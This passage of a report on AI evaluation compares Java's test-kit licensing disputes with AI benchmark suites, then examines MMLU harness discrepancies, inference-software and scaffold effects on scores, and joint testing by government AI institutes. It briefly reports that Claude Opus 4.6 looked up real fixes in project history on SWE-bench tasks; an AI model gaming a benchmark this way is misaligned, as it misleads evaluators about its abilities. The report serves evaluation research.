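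Sun said little in public. *Sun's Initial Response to the Open Letter by Apache* (Ottinger, 2007) reports that Sun said it had many stakeholders and could not please them all. Sun also said it was working on an open-source Java, including test kits, under the GNU General Public License (GPL). Simon Phipps, who spoke for Sun on open source, wrote that the matter was too complex for "one-sided open letters", in a comment reproduced in *A Response from Sun* (Eclipse Foundation, 2007). In August 2007, Sun opened the kit, but only to OpenJDK, its own open-source version of Java, and programs derived from it (InfoQ, *Sun Releases JCK to OpenJDK and its Derivatives*, 2007).

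One argument for control is that Java is useful because programs run the same way everywhere, and incompatible copies would destroy that. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source code, so others can inspect and copy the changes, but Apache's licence allows closed versions. The Java developer headius, who regretted Oracle's stance, conceded in *Quick Thoughts on Oracle/Apache and the Java TCK* (2010) that companies could in theory have spread closed, subtly incompatible versions of Harmony, although he thought this unlikely. Oracle made a similar case when Apache left the JCP, claiming a responsibility to keep the Java standard uniform for millions of developers (statement reprinted in LXer, *Oracle Response to Apache Departure from JCP*, 2010).

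The other argument is that somebody has to pay for a large test suite and for the language itself. Oracle explains in *The OpenJDK Community TCK License Agreement (OCTLA)* (2018) that developers of independent implementations buy commercial licences, and that this income helps to fund Java's development. It regards the free licence as a benefit for people who contribute to OpenJDK, and says it has continued the policy it inherited from Sun.

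The fear of incompatible copies is a good reason to have a test kit and to protect the word "compatible". It doesn't explain the field-of-use restriction, because a kiosk running tested software is as compatible as a desktop running it. The restriction makes more sense as protection for income from Java on specialised devices. Apache replied that a company could avoid Sun's fees only by distributing Harmony's tested builds unchanged, and would still have to license the Java brand. Some device makers might have accepted those conditions, so Sun had a commercial interest to protect. But Sun had signed an agreement that, on Apache's reading, ruled out the restriction. No court decided whether that reading was right.

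### The vote in 2010

Oracle supported Apache's position before it owned Java. *Oracle replies to the ASF* (Colebourne, 2010) reproduces a 2007 resolution that asked Sun to offer the kit without field-of-use restrictions, so that "organizations including Apache" could use it. Oracle's representative, Don Deutsch, voted for the resolution. Three years later, as Oracle's head of standards, Deutsch signed a statement that the company was licensing its kits on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory terms".

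By then Oracle had told the JCP's executive committee in Bonn that it would not drop the restriction, and Apache accepted that this was final, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Statement by the ASF Board on recent Java-related events*. The committee had to approve work on Java SE 7 and 8, so Apache used its one remaining means of pressure and asked the other members to vote against SE 7. Oracle objected that this would prolong years of delay and stagnation, which carried weight because many Java developers with no stake in Harmony were waiting for a new version.

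The committee approved both versions by 12 votes to 3, with Apache, Google and the individual member Tim Peierls voting against, according to Silicon UK's *Apache Blasts Oracle As It Resigns From JCP*. Members were voting on the new versions as well as the licence, and Apache itself supported the technical plans, so the result doesn't show that 12 members thought the licence was fair.

Apache resigned from the committee in December 2010, soon after members had re-elected it with 95 per cent support. Apache wrote in *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* that most of the committee's members, including Oracle, had publicly opposed such restrictions. It concluded that a specification lead could now license Java on whatever terms it liked. Peierls and another individual member, Doug Lea, also resigned over the issue. Apache retired Harmony in 2011.

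### The kits today

Apache Software Foundation's *The ASF’s Position on Oracle’s TCK License* says that after Apache resigned, its access to other Oracle kits, besides the one it had been fighting for, also expired. Apache could still use kits from owners with more permissive terms, such as Red Hat, which had published its kit for Bean Validation, a Java specification for checking data, under Apache's own licence.

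Enterprise Java has since moved to that more open model. In 2017, Oracle began handing it over to the Eclipse Foundation, a non-profit, which renamed it Jakarta EE. The foundation develops the test kits in public, so outsiders can see even small disputes about procedure. For example, a user complained on GitHub that one kit's instructions for appeals did not match the official process. *Update appeals escalation language to match the Jakarta EE TCK Process* (marko-bekhta, 2025) corrected similar instructions in the data validation kit.

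Oracle still controls the test kit for Java SE. Developers can get it in two ways, and the terms depend on whose code they start from.

| | Derived from OpenJDK | Independent implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | None | $100,000 a year for companies, none for qualifying non-profits and individuals |
| Licence for the tested software | GPL only | No particular licence, but Oracle withholds its rights from anyone who redistributes the software commercially |
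| Field of use | No restriction | General-purpose desktop computers and servers |

The left column is based on Oracle's *OpenJDK Community TCK and EA TCK License Agreement V 3.0* (2017), which covers Java SE 9 and later. Oracle has since issued a newer text for version 21 onwards. The right column is based on Oracle's *Stand-Alone TCK License Agreement* (2026), which Oracle filed in May for Java SE 28. Its attached schedule still refers to version 21, so the final text may differ.

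Nearly twenty years after Apache's letter, the stand-alone agreement still excludes kiosks, among other uses. It also requires a tested product to have a main purpose "substantially different" from a stand-alone implementation of Java. Read literally, that requirement would exclude Harmony, although in the same document Oracle offers the kit free to non-profits that write an independent implementation.

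Most distributors have little reason to object, because they build on OpenJDK. OpenJDK's *OCTLA Signatories List* names 19 organisations and individuals with the free licence for Java SE 21 or later, including Amazon, Microsoft, Red Hat and SAP. All 18 members of the executive committee voted for Java SE 27 in August 2026, according to the Java Community Process's *JSR 402 Ballot Results* (2026), and nine of those members are on the OpenJDK list.

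The arrangement works well for these companies because they get a demanding test suite free and their customers can switch between compatible versions of Java. But the terms also encourage developers to use Oracle's code. Implementations that contain none of it, the only ones Oracle counts as independent, face the higher fee and the narrower field of use. Unlike the programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote separately, versions derived from OpenJDK may agree because they share the same code, including its mistakes.

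### Terms to ask about in an AI evaluation suite

The owner of a set of evaluator fixtures could gain similar power. Suppose a company that develops AI models owns the best set, and governments accept reports only from evaluators whose scorers pass it. If the company's own agents behaved badly, it could license the fixtures for scoring chat transcripts but not for scoring agents. Even if every expected verdict were correct and the approved evaluators agreed with one another, none of them could issue an accepted report on the agents.

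Web Platform Tests avoids this problem because no company owns it and anyone can run it. If an AI test suite has an owner, evaluators should read its licence as carefully as its fixtures. Java's experience suggests six terms to check.

1. Access. OpenJDK's *Gaining Access to the JCK* tells applicants for the free licence that a screening committee and Oracle will review their request. Evaluators should find out whether published criteria settle such a request or the owner can refuse a critic. They should also ask who sees new items early. The expert group for Java SE 25 received the draft kit before release, as Iris (2025), in *JSR 400 (Java SE 25) Final Release Specification, RI, and TCK*, mentions. Rules on access matter even more for a suite with hidden items, because outsiders cannot inspect those at all.
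2. Cost. A fee of $100,000 a year would be minor for a large technology company and prohibitive for a small non-profit evaluator. Discounts can carry conditions too. Oracle's free rate is for non-commercial implementations, which it defines partly as those that nobody uses for "strategic gain or advantage against Oracle". An evaluator whose reports harm the owner's business should not lose a discount for that reason.
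3. Permitted uses. Both of Oracle's licences forbid licensees to test somebody else's product with the kit. Under such a rule, one AI evaluator could not run shared fixtures on another's scorer, even if it suspected a fault. The stand-alone licence also forbids them to develop another test suite for the same specification. Park and colleagues found gaps in Test262 by building a rival set of tests.
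4. Permission to publish results. The JCP's rules say that implementers must be free to discuss detailed test results in public. Oracle lets licensees share results and relevant excerpts from the tests, but not claim that a product is "90% compatible" or more compatible than a rival. There is some sense in this, given how misleading a pass rate can be. But Ladybird could not have published its monthly progress under such a rule, and AI evaluators need to be able to report which fixtures a scorer failed.
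5. Renewal and withdrawal. A Java specification lead must keep offering the licence it published with a release, apart from reasonable price rises, but may change the terms for the next version. Oracle can also end the stand-alone agreement if a licensee claims that Java infringes one of its patents. An AI evaluator should know whether it could lose access after publishing an unwelcome report.
6. Right of appeal. An implementer who thinks a Java test is wrong can challenge it, first through a process that the specification lead sets up and then before the executive committee. The committee can overrule the lead by a two-thirds majority with at least five votes in favour, and the lead then has 30 days to make the correction. This procedure would not have helped Harmony, whose complaint was about the licence. When committee members believe that proposed licence terms break the JCP's guidelines,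 they have to wait for an opinion from Oracle's legal department.

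## One benchmark in several harnesses

Most AI benchmarks have no gatekeeper like Sun or Oracle, which could decide who ran Java's test kit. Anyone can download the questions and run them on a model with any harness. Evaluators who use the same questions can still publish different results. A well-documented case from 2023 involved MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, ran a public leaderboard for open models. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traces the gap to the evaluation software. The leaderboard used a harness from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, while the LLaMA team had adapted the code that MMLU's creators wrote at Berkeley. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of evaluations, contained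 a third implementation of MMLU. Hugging Face ran all three on the same eight models, which amounted to a differential test.

### One question in three prompts

One MMLU question is, "How did the 2008 financial crisis affect America's international reputation?" The right answer, A, is that it damaged support for the American model of political economy and capitalism. The three harnesses sent models the same question and options with slightly different text around them.

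| Part of the prompt | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." | The same, with an extra space | None |
| Before the question | Nothing | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Before the options | Nothing | Nothing | "Choices:" |
| Last line | "Answer:" | "Answer:" | "Answer:" |

A person would hardly notice these differences. The harnesses differed more in how they worked out which answer the model had chosen.

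### Letters, generated text and whole answers

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The three harnesses used these probabilities in different ways.

1. The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the model's answer.
2. HELM let the model generate its answer, and marked it right only if the text was the correct letter.
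3. The EleutherAI harness, in its January 2023 version, compared the probabilities of the four whole answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it.

Hugging Face gives the example of a model that rates "Zygote" as the most probable next word but ranks the correct answer letter above the other three. The original code compares only the four letters, so it gives the model a point, while HELM gives it none.

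The third method has to combine the probabilities of many tokens. For an answer made up of tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, it adds their logarithms:

score = log P(*t*₁) + log P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁ … *t*ₙ₋₁).

Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, which puts long answers at a disadvantage, so a harness may divide the sum by the number of tokens. Suppose one answer has 5 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, and another has 15 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The sums are −3.5 and −7.7, so the short answer wins. After division the scores are −0.69 and −0.51, so the long answer wins. A harness that divides and one that doesn't would therefore record different choices for the same model.

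The results for four of the eight models were as follows.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 0.636 | 0.637 | 0.488 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.558 | 0.571 | 0.527 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.351 | 0.339 | 0.342 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.254 | 0.278 | 0.350 |

LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B clearly under the first two methods and lost to it under the third. The two smaller models also changed places.

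Scores from the original code and HELM differed by at most 2.4 points on each of the eight models, although the two would treat "Zygote" differently. All three harnesses put five solved examples before each question, which probably led the models to reply with a letter, so such cases were rare. The whole-answer method gave scores that differed more from the other two. It depends on how natural the wording of each option is, so a model that can identify A as the right answer may still assign a higher probability to the wording of C. That would explain why the strongest models lost points, while the weakest gained them. Falcon-7B scored close to chance under the original code but 35 per cent with whole answers. It may have learnt some of the material without learning to connect an answer with its letter.

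### The original code becomes the standard

None of the three methods resulted from a programming error. Hugging Face suggested that the best method might be the one that gave models the highest average score. It thought this rule would favour the original code, but in Hugging Face's own results HELM was slightly ahead, at 0.426 to 0.423. It also had doubts about the original code, because restricting the choice to four letters may help weak models too much, and companies with closed models do not always let outsiders see the probabilities.

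While Hugging Face was still writing its post, contributors changed the EleutherAI harness to resemble the original MMLU code and match its numbers, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard's models. In practice, the first implementation became the reference, as MRI did for Ruby. This was a sensible way to make new scores comparable with published ones, but it left open whether MMLU should score models on knowing an answer or on picking the right letter.

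It also applied only to the harnesses that changed. Zhao and colleagues describe a later report from users who got different MMLU scores for the same model from the EleutherAI harness and OpenCompass, again because the prompts and scoring differed. A few evaluator fixtures would have exposed both discrepancies. One could store the exact prompt a harness should build for the question about the financial crisis. Another could store a set of probabilities in which "Zygote" ranks first, along with the result the scorer should return.

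### Faults found in 57 harnesses

Harnesses also contain plain mistakes. Missing features accounted for 24.3 per cent of the 16,560 problem reports that Zhao and colleagues classified, poor documentation for 20.3 per cent and missing checks on data for 17.2 per cent. The 8.3 per cent mentioned earlier were reports of code that ran normally but computed the wrong result. A little over half of those concerned the stage at which a harness scores outputs and combines the scores.

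One such fault was in the code for intersection over union, a measure for programs that mark objects in pictures. It divides the area the program marked correctly by the total area marked by either the program or the answer key. The code left the area the program had marked wrongly out of that total. If a cat covers 100 pixels and a program marks those and another 100 beside them, it should score 50 per cent, but the faulty code gave it 100 per cent. A single fixture with this picture would have caught the error.

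The EleutherAI harness once gave a model almost perfect scores for its summaries of long documents. The harness's code for BBQ, a test of social bias, also assumed that the answers meaning "unknown" were always in certain positions in a list. When it was run on a dataset with a different layout, it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without an error message.

One user found the picture fault by checking the output against a reference implementation, and another found the summary fault by comparing the scores with a published paper. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend differential testing of each measure before release. They also suggest checking that each measure follows rules that must hold whatever the correct score is. For example, replacing a summary with a perfect one should never lower the score.

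These percentages measure how often people report a kind of problem, not how much damage it does, so a question about unclear instructions counts the same as a fault that corrupts every published score. They also omit faults that nobody noticed, and only 8.8 per cent of the harnesses can warn users when scores drop between runs.

### Differences due to chance

Harnesses still vary, but the effect on scores for simple question sets can now be small. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared how four popular code libraries present GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. All four worded the prompt differently, only some told the model to think step by step, and the default temperature ranged from 0 to 1. Epoch AI then tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI that reasons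 before it answers. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent, and Epoch AI judged the differences not statistically significant.

If a model answers a proportion *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score (the typical size of the chance variation) is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 77 per cent on 198 questions, this is 3.0 points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 4.2 points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 8.3 points in about one in twenty pairs of runs, so a gap of 6 points is unremarkable.

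However, 4.2 points is an upper bound, because every run used the same 198 questions. Suppose the model always gets 132 of them right and 26 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. Its average is still about 77 per cent, but only the 40 uncertain questions can differ between runs, so the standard error of the difference falls to 2.3 points. A gap of 6 points would then be surprising between two runs picked in advance, but 74 and 80 were the lowest and highest of several results, which lie further apart than a typical pair. The best reason to attribute the gap to chance is that Epoch AI saw variation of this size when it left the implementation unchanged.

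The prompts may still have had an effect, because a real difference of three points would usually go unnoticed with 198 questions. By the same formula, a three-point gap between independent runs would need about 1,500 questions to be statistically significant. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the standard error of LLaMA-65B's score was about 0.4 points, and chance cannot explain the 15 points it lost in the EleutherAI harness.

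### Twenty-six ways to run a test

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, August 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion than Epoch AI's. Parupudi gave 12 open models 3,679 questions from MMLU and three other multiple-choice benchmarks. Each model answered every question under 26 configurations, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and the scoring method. The temperature was set to zero to avoid random sampling. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored between 31 and 89 per cent, depending on the configuration.

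In 24 of the 26 configurations, the model wrote its answer. The low scores come largely from the other two, in which the harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, the method that caused trouble in 2023. Parupudi includes these two because widely used evaluation code still scores this way by default, but concedes that they produce much of the effect. Gemma 4 31B fell from first place to ninth and tenth in these configurations. Anyone who considers the method unsuitable for chat models can discard these results.

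The winner still varies across the remaining 24 configurations. With one pair of otherwise matching prompts, Gemma 4 31B came first when the options were labelled with letters, and Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba, came first when they were labelled with digits, in all six orders of the options. The labels are unlikely to change what a model knows. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the harness could not parse, so some models may have replied in a form that the scorer did not recognise. That would be a fault to fix in the harness, and a fixture containing such a reply could reveal it.

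Parupudi also reports that, on average, 85 per cent of the answers credited to a model become wrong under at least one other configuration. The large number of configurations accounts for part of this. An answer with a 95 per cent chance of staying correct under each of 26 independent changes would stay correct under all of them only 26 per cent of the time. The paper also reports that models next to each other in the ranking are tied on the questions that both answer consistently under every configuration. Only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions meet that condition for any pair, and these are presumably very easy or impossible for both models, so a tie is to be expected.

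Epoch AI and Parupudi can both be right. Epoch AI tested a model that reasons at length before answering, with prompts that any such model would understand. Parupudi tested models of up to 70 billion parameters without asking them to reason first, and included a scoring method that works poorly for some of them. Safety evaluators mostly work in conditions like Epoch AI's, so they can expect differences in prompts to change scores only slightly if they check that the scorer reads every answer correctly.

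### The software that runs the model

Harnesses usually run open models through separate inference software, which loads the model and generates its text. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models through five such programs on the same graphics card. In one set of runs, the programs always selected the most probable next token, which eliminated random sampling. They used Hugging Face's Transformers library as the baseline and averaged the differences over 14 measures.

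The effect depended heavily on the model. Results for Google's Gemma never moved by more than 1 point on average. Results for Meta's Llama moved by 5.5 points in Ollama and 4.9 in LangChain, but only 0.1 in vLLM. LangChain used the same copy of the model as the baseline, so the shift there must come from how LangChain prepared the prompt. Ollama uses both a converted copy of the model and its own prompt handling, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two.

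The score of Alibaba's Qwen changed by 2.5 points in vLLM, which Masoudian and colleagues attribute to rounding. Computers round after each calculation, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. If two words are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Another possible cause is a difference in default settings. The researchers' list shows that the Transformers library applies a penalty for repeated words to this Qwen model but not to the other two, while vLLM applies none to any of them. The researchers do not mention fixing the penalty in these runs. When they fixed it in a later set, Qwen's average difference on factual benchmarks fell from 1.7 to 0.7 points, even though they had also introduced random sampling. If the penalty is the cause, changing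 one line of configuration would remove most of the disagreement, whereas rounding differences are much harder to eliminate.

Scores also hide some changes. If one program misses ten questions that another gets right, and the other misses nine that the first gets right, their scores differ by one question although 19 answers have changed. Masoudian and colleagues saw this pattern in almost every case where many answers changed. Evaluators who quote individual replies as evidence of dangerous behaviour should therefore repeat them in the same software before drawing conclusions.

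These models had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the models that safety evaluators worry about. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared inference software on models of up to 30 billion parameters, and according to Masoudian and colleagues, those models' results also depend on the software. The largest gap comes from a problem report in the 57-harness study. In the EleutherAI harness, Llama-2-7B scored 0.615 on a trivia test in vLLM and 0.070 in the Transformers library, because the two programs handled the text in incompatible ways. A gap that large is easy to notice once someone runs the test in both programs.

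Evaluators often rent access to an open model instead of running it themselves. Epoch AI found that the choice of provider affected scores more than anything else it examined. Some providers returned empty replies, cut answers short or refused requests when busy. The setting for how long gpt-oss should reason did not reach Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. These faults were more common with new models than with established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test a model as soon as it comes out.

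In this comparison, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. In its regular benchmark results, it normally resolves all errors before publishing a score. A fixture for the reporting rule could keep two evaluators from treating such failures differently.

### Agents and their scaffolds

The gaps grow when the model works as an agent. SWE-bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark, asks an agent to fix faults or add features in real software projects. The harness then runs the project's tests on the changed code. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, solved 45.9 per cent of the 731 public tasks with SWE-agent, a standard scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with 55.4 per cent for the same model in Claude Code,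 Anthropic's coding product. (That paper uses "harness" for what this report calls a scaffold.) The standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so a gap of 9.5 points is too large to be chance.

It is less clear whether the scaffold explains all of the difference. Zhang and colleagues took the higher figure from a page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, and Quesma (2026) lists that figure as self-reported. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports that Augment Code, which makes a competing product called Auggie, got 49.8 per cent when it ran Claude Code with Opus 4.5 on the 731 tasks. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, reports 51.4 per cent with Terminus-2, a plain scaffold that gives the model only a command line.

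| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Source of the score | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Claude Code | Quesma | 55.4% |

The two results for Claude Code are 5.6 points apart, while the three products that Augment Code itself tested are within about 2 points of each other. Joobandi attributes Auggie's lead to its better code search, but a 2-point lead on 731 tasks could easily be luck. The version of Claude Code, the time limit or the handling of failed runs may affect the score as much as the choice between these products.

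Other comparisons do show large scaffold effects. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. These models are now dated. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, solved 89.9 per cent of SWE-bench Pro in Anthropic's own tests, according to Morph. Scaffolds will matter less on this benchmark as scores approach 100 per cent, but evaluators will presumably move on to harder tasks, where scaffolds could again matter more.

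Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds often matter more than models. They tested three models in three increasingly sophisticated scaffolds on 100 tasks and ran each combination twice.

| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. Scaffolds accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as models. But the researchers had chosen models that were close together on a leaderboard and scaffolds that were far apart, so a large ratio was almost certain. They acknowledge that the ratio is not universal. They count six cases in which two models swapped order between scaffolds, but some of these rest on a lead of half a point,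 which is one solved task in 200 attempts. The results are good evidence that a better scaffold helps, but only weak evidence about which model suits which scaffold.

The gap between two mature scaffolds may be smaller. Morph summarises a September 2026 test by imec, a Belgian research centre, which ran two open models in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and a third scaffold called Pi. The models solved between 44 and 52 per cent of 64 tasks, but with so few tasks, the test could have missed a real difference of 10 points.

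### Whether a fixed scaffold is fair

Running every model in one scaffold removes one difference between their scores, but the scaffold may still suit some models better than others. Willison argues for comparing models this way on SWE-bench, whose maintainers give every model the same instructions, and adds that such a test cannot measure the quality of each company's own scaffold.

CAIS and Scale Labs each compared Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a single scaffold, and they got opposite results.

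| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent (Scale Labs) | 51.9% | 59.1% |
| Terminus-2 (CAIS) | 56.7% | 50.5% |

Both gaps are larger than chance would usually produce. Terminus-2 probably puts OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, since CAIS found that they consistently do better in Codex. GPT-5.4 gained about 4 points there, and the older GPT-5 gained 25.

The two organisations also prepared the tasks differently. CAIS noticed that agents could look up the real fix in a project's stored history or on the internet, and closed off both routes as far as it could. In March 2026, according to Morph, a user found that Opus 4.6 had used the stored history on 21 per cent of 100 tasks in mini-swe-agent. It is not known whether Scale Labs ran a corrected version. Even so, the leak is unlikely to explain the reversal, because if the routes were open they could only have helped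 Claude on Scale Labs' leaderboard, where it scored below GPT-5.4. A separate audit caught Opus 4.6 copying fixes but did not catch GPT-5.4 doing so.

A more serious drawback for safety evaluators is that a fixed scaffold can understate the risk of misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model will use the best scaffold available. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that solved half the tasks in a benchmark like this one, Claude Opus 4.5 would have fallen below the threshold in SWE-agent and crossed it in Terminus-2. Epoch AI therefore recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading products for finding out what a model can do. It warns that adapting the scaffold to each model can turn into tuning it for the benchmark.

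Two evaluators of one model could run the benchmark twice. In the first run, they would use an identical scaffold, so a gap larger than chance would explain would point to a fault or an unnoticed difference in someone's harness. In the second, each would try to get the best performance it could, and a gap would show that one team had found abilities the other had missed. If they published only the second result, readers could not tell a fault from a difference in the evaluators' skill.

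Scaffolds with the same name can still differ in their settings. Scale Labs ran some models on its leaderboard with a limit of 50 turns and a capped budget, and others with a limit of 250 turns and no budget cap. Zhang and colleagues propose that every published score come with a card listing such details, including the tools, limits and retry rules.

The card should also list the tasks. OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for two of its models because of technical problems, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* covers 484. A model that solved 70 per cent of 477 tasks would score 66.8 per cent if the missing 23 counted as failures. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* reports that an OpenAI audit in July 2026 found 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks broken. In September, Scale AI released a second version with 642 checked tasks to replace the original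 731, and anyone who downloads the benchmark without naming a version now gets the new one.

Every task in the new version comes with a reference solution, and Scale AI reports that all 642 solutions pass. An evaluator can run these solutions through its own harness before testing a model. Any failure points to a fault in the harness or its setup. In July, for example, a contributor reported that the original harness could time out on slow test suites after 60 seconds and record the task as unsolved, with no visible error. A reference solution for one of those tasks would have failed in the same way.

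A task can be faulty even if its reference solution passes. In one task from the original set, the written instructions were to return an empty value, but the test accepted only a different one. The reference solution passed because it did not follow the instructions, while an agent that did follow them failed.

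## Government institutes testing the same models together

When Scale Labs, CAIS and others published different scores for Claude Opus 4.5, outsiders could only guess at the reasons. Government institutes have tried to find the causes of such differences more directly by testing the same model together and sharing their code. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has completed three of these joint exercises. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

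The institutes wanted to study testing methods, not rank models. The first exercise covered only one model, and in the later two the institutes reported scores under labels such as "Model A".

### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the passage does not answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that both benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models, but this hardly mattered because the exercise was a study of procedure. The technical teams met weekly and recorded their settings, such as the temperature and the maximum reply length.

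On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one.

| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (at first 89.9%) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
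| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the GSM8K gap to differences in how each harness extracted the answer from a reply and how many tokens it allowed for the reasoning. For example, if a model reaches the right answer after 400 tokens of arithmetic, a harness that stops it at 300 tokens never receives that answer. A harness that takes the first number in the reply may record a quantity from the question instead.

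GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If Singapore used them all, its score rose by about 83 correct answers without any change to the model. Two test cases for the evaluation code, one for extracting the number from a long reply and one for the token limit in the request, could have revealed the problem before the institutes ran the model.

The British and American scores still differed by 1.6 points after debugging. The margins in the table match the standard errors for 1,319 questions, so the gap is about two standard errors. Chance could just about produce a gap that large, but it is a less likely explanation when everyone uses the same questions. The British team's different choice of worked examples may have had a small effect. The network treated the results as aligned, which is reasonable for a pilot, but evaluators who want to confirm each other's results should decide beforehand how large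 a gap they will accept.

On SQuAD2.0, the institutes varied the prompts on purpose. The American team also spent extra time improving its prompt for this benchmark, and scored 9.4 points more than the British. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision *P*, the share of the words in the reply that belong to the expected answer, and recall *R*, the share of the expected words that the reply contains:

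F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If the expected answer is "France" and the model replies "Normandy is located in France", recall is 1 but precision is 1/5, so the reply scores 0.33, while "France" alone would score 1. Detailed instructions can therefore raise the score just by making the model's answers shorter. The institutes did not measure this effect separately from that of step-by-step reasoning.

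The teams got different SQuAD2.0 scores because they gave the same model different amounts of help. None of them had made a mistake, so no fixture could have settled which score was right. The network's remedy was to report the range of scores across prompting strategies, along with the choices behind each.

The pilot's third benchmark, MMMLU, contains questions in fourteen languages. Only the American institute ran it, so its results could not be compared with another institute's. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the American team had written all the reasoning examples in English.

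### Moonshot and Inspect

The pilot also used two evaluation platforms, Singapore's Moonshot and Britain's Inspect. Both provide ready-made benchmarks and the common parts of a harness, such as the code that queries a model and logs its replies. The network wanted to discuss how to make such tools work together. It did not publish separate scores for the two platforms, so evaluators cannot tell from the pilot whether moving a benchmark from one to the other would change the result.

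In the next two exercises, the institutes largely avoided the question of whether different tools agree by choosing one platform for each part of the work. They used Moonshot for the main tests of safeguards and Inspect for cybersecurity. This was a practical way to keep results consistent within an exercise, but evaluators who use different platforms still need an answer. They could get one with little effort by differential testing, which here means running both tools on the same stored replies and comparing the results.

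### Ten languages and one harness

The institutes decided much more in advance for the second exercise, reported in February 2025. Singapore ran the main tests for all ten languages itself, on two open models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (using tricks to get past a model's safeguards). Other institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and assessed the replies in languages their staff knew. Singapore gave them a common annotation guide and a spreadsheet tool for calculating the rates.

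Britain ran a separate cybersecurity test after the participants agreed on the prompts, the temperature, a limit of 100 messages and ten attempts per task. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the participants say this agreement saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling logs.

With one institute running the harness, most of the disagreement was over scoring. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge's verdicts with those of human annotators. They differed on 18.9 per cent of replies in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages.

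The judge most often made mistakes on replies that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one example, the user had some of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained that the hair needed its root and proper storage, and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning. The annotators rejected it because the detail seemed to endorse and enable the test. Evaluators A and B disagreed in the same way about the reply on door locks.

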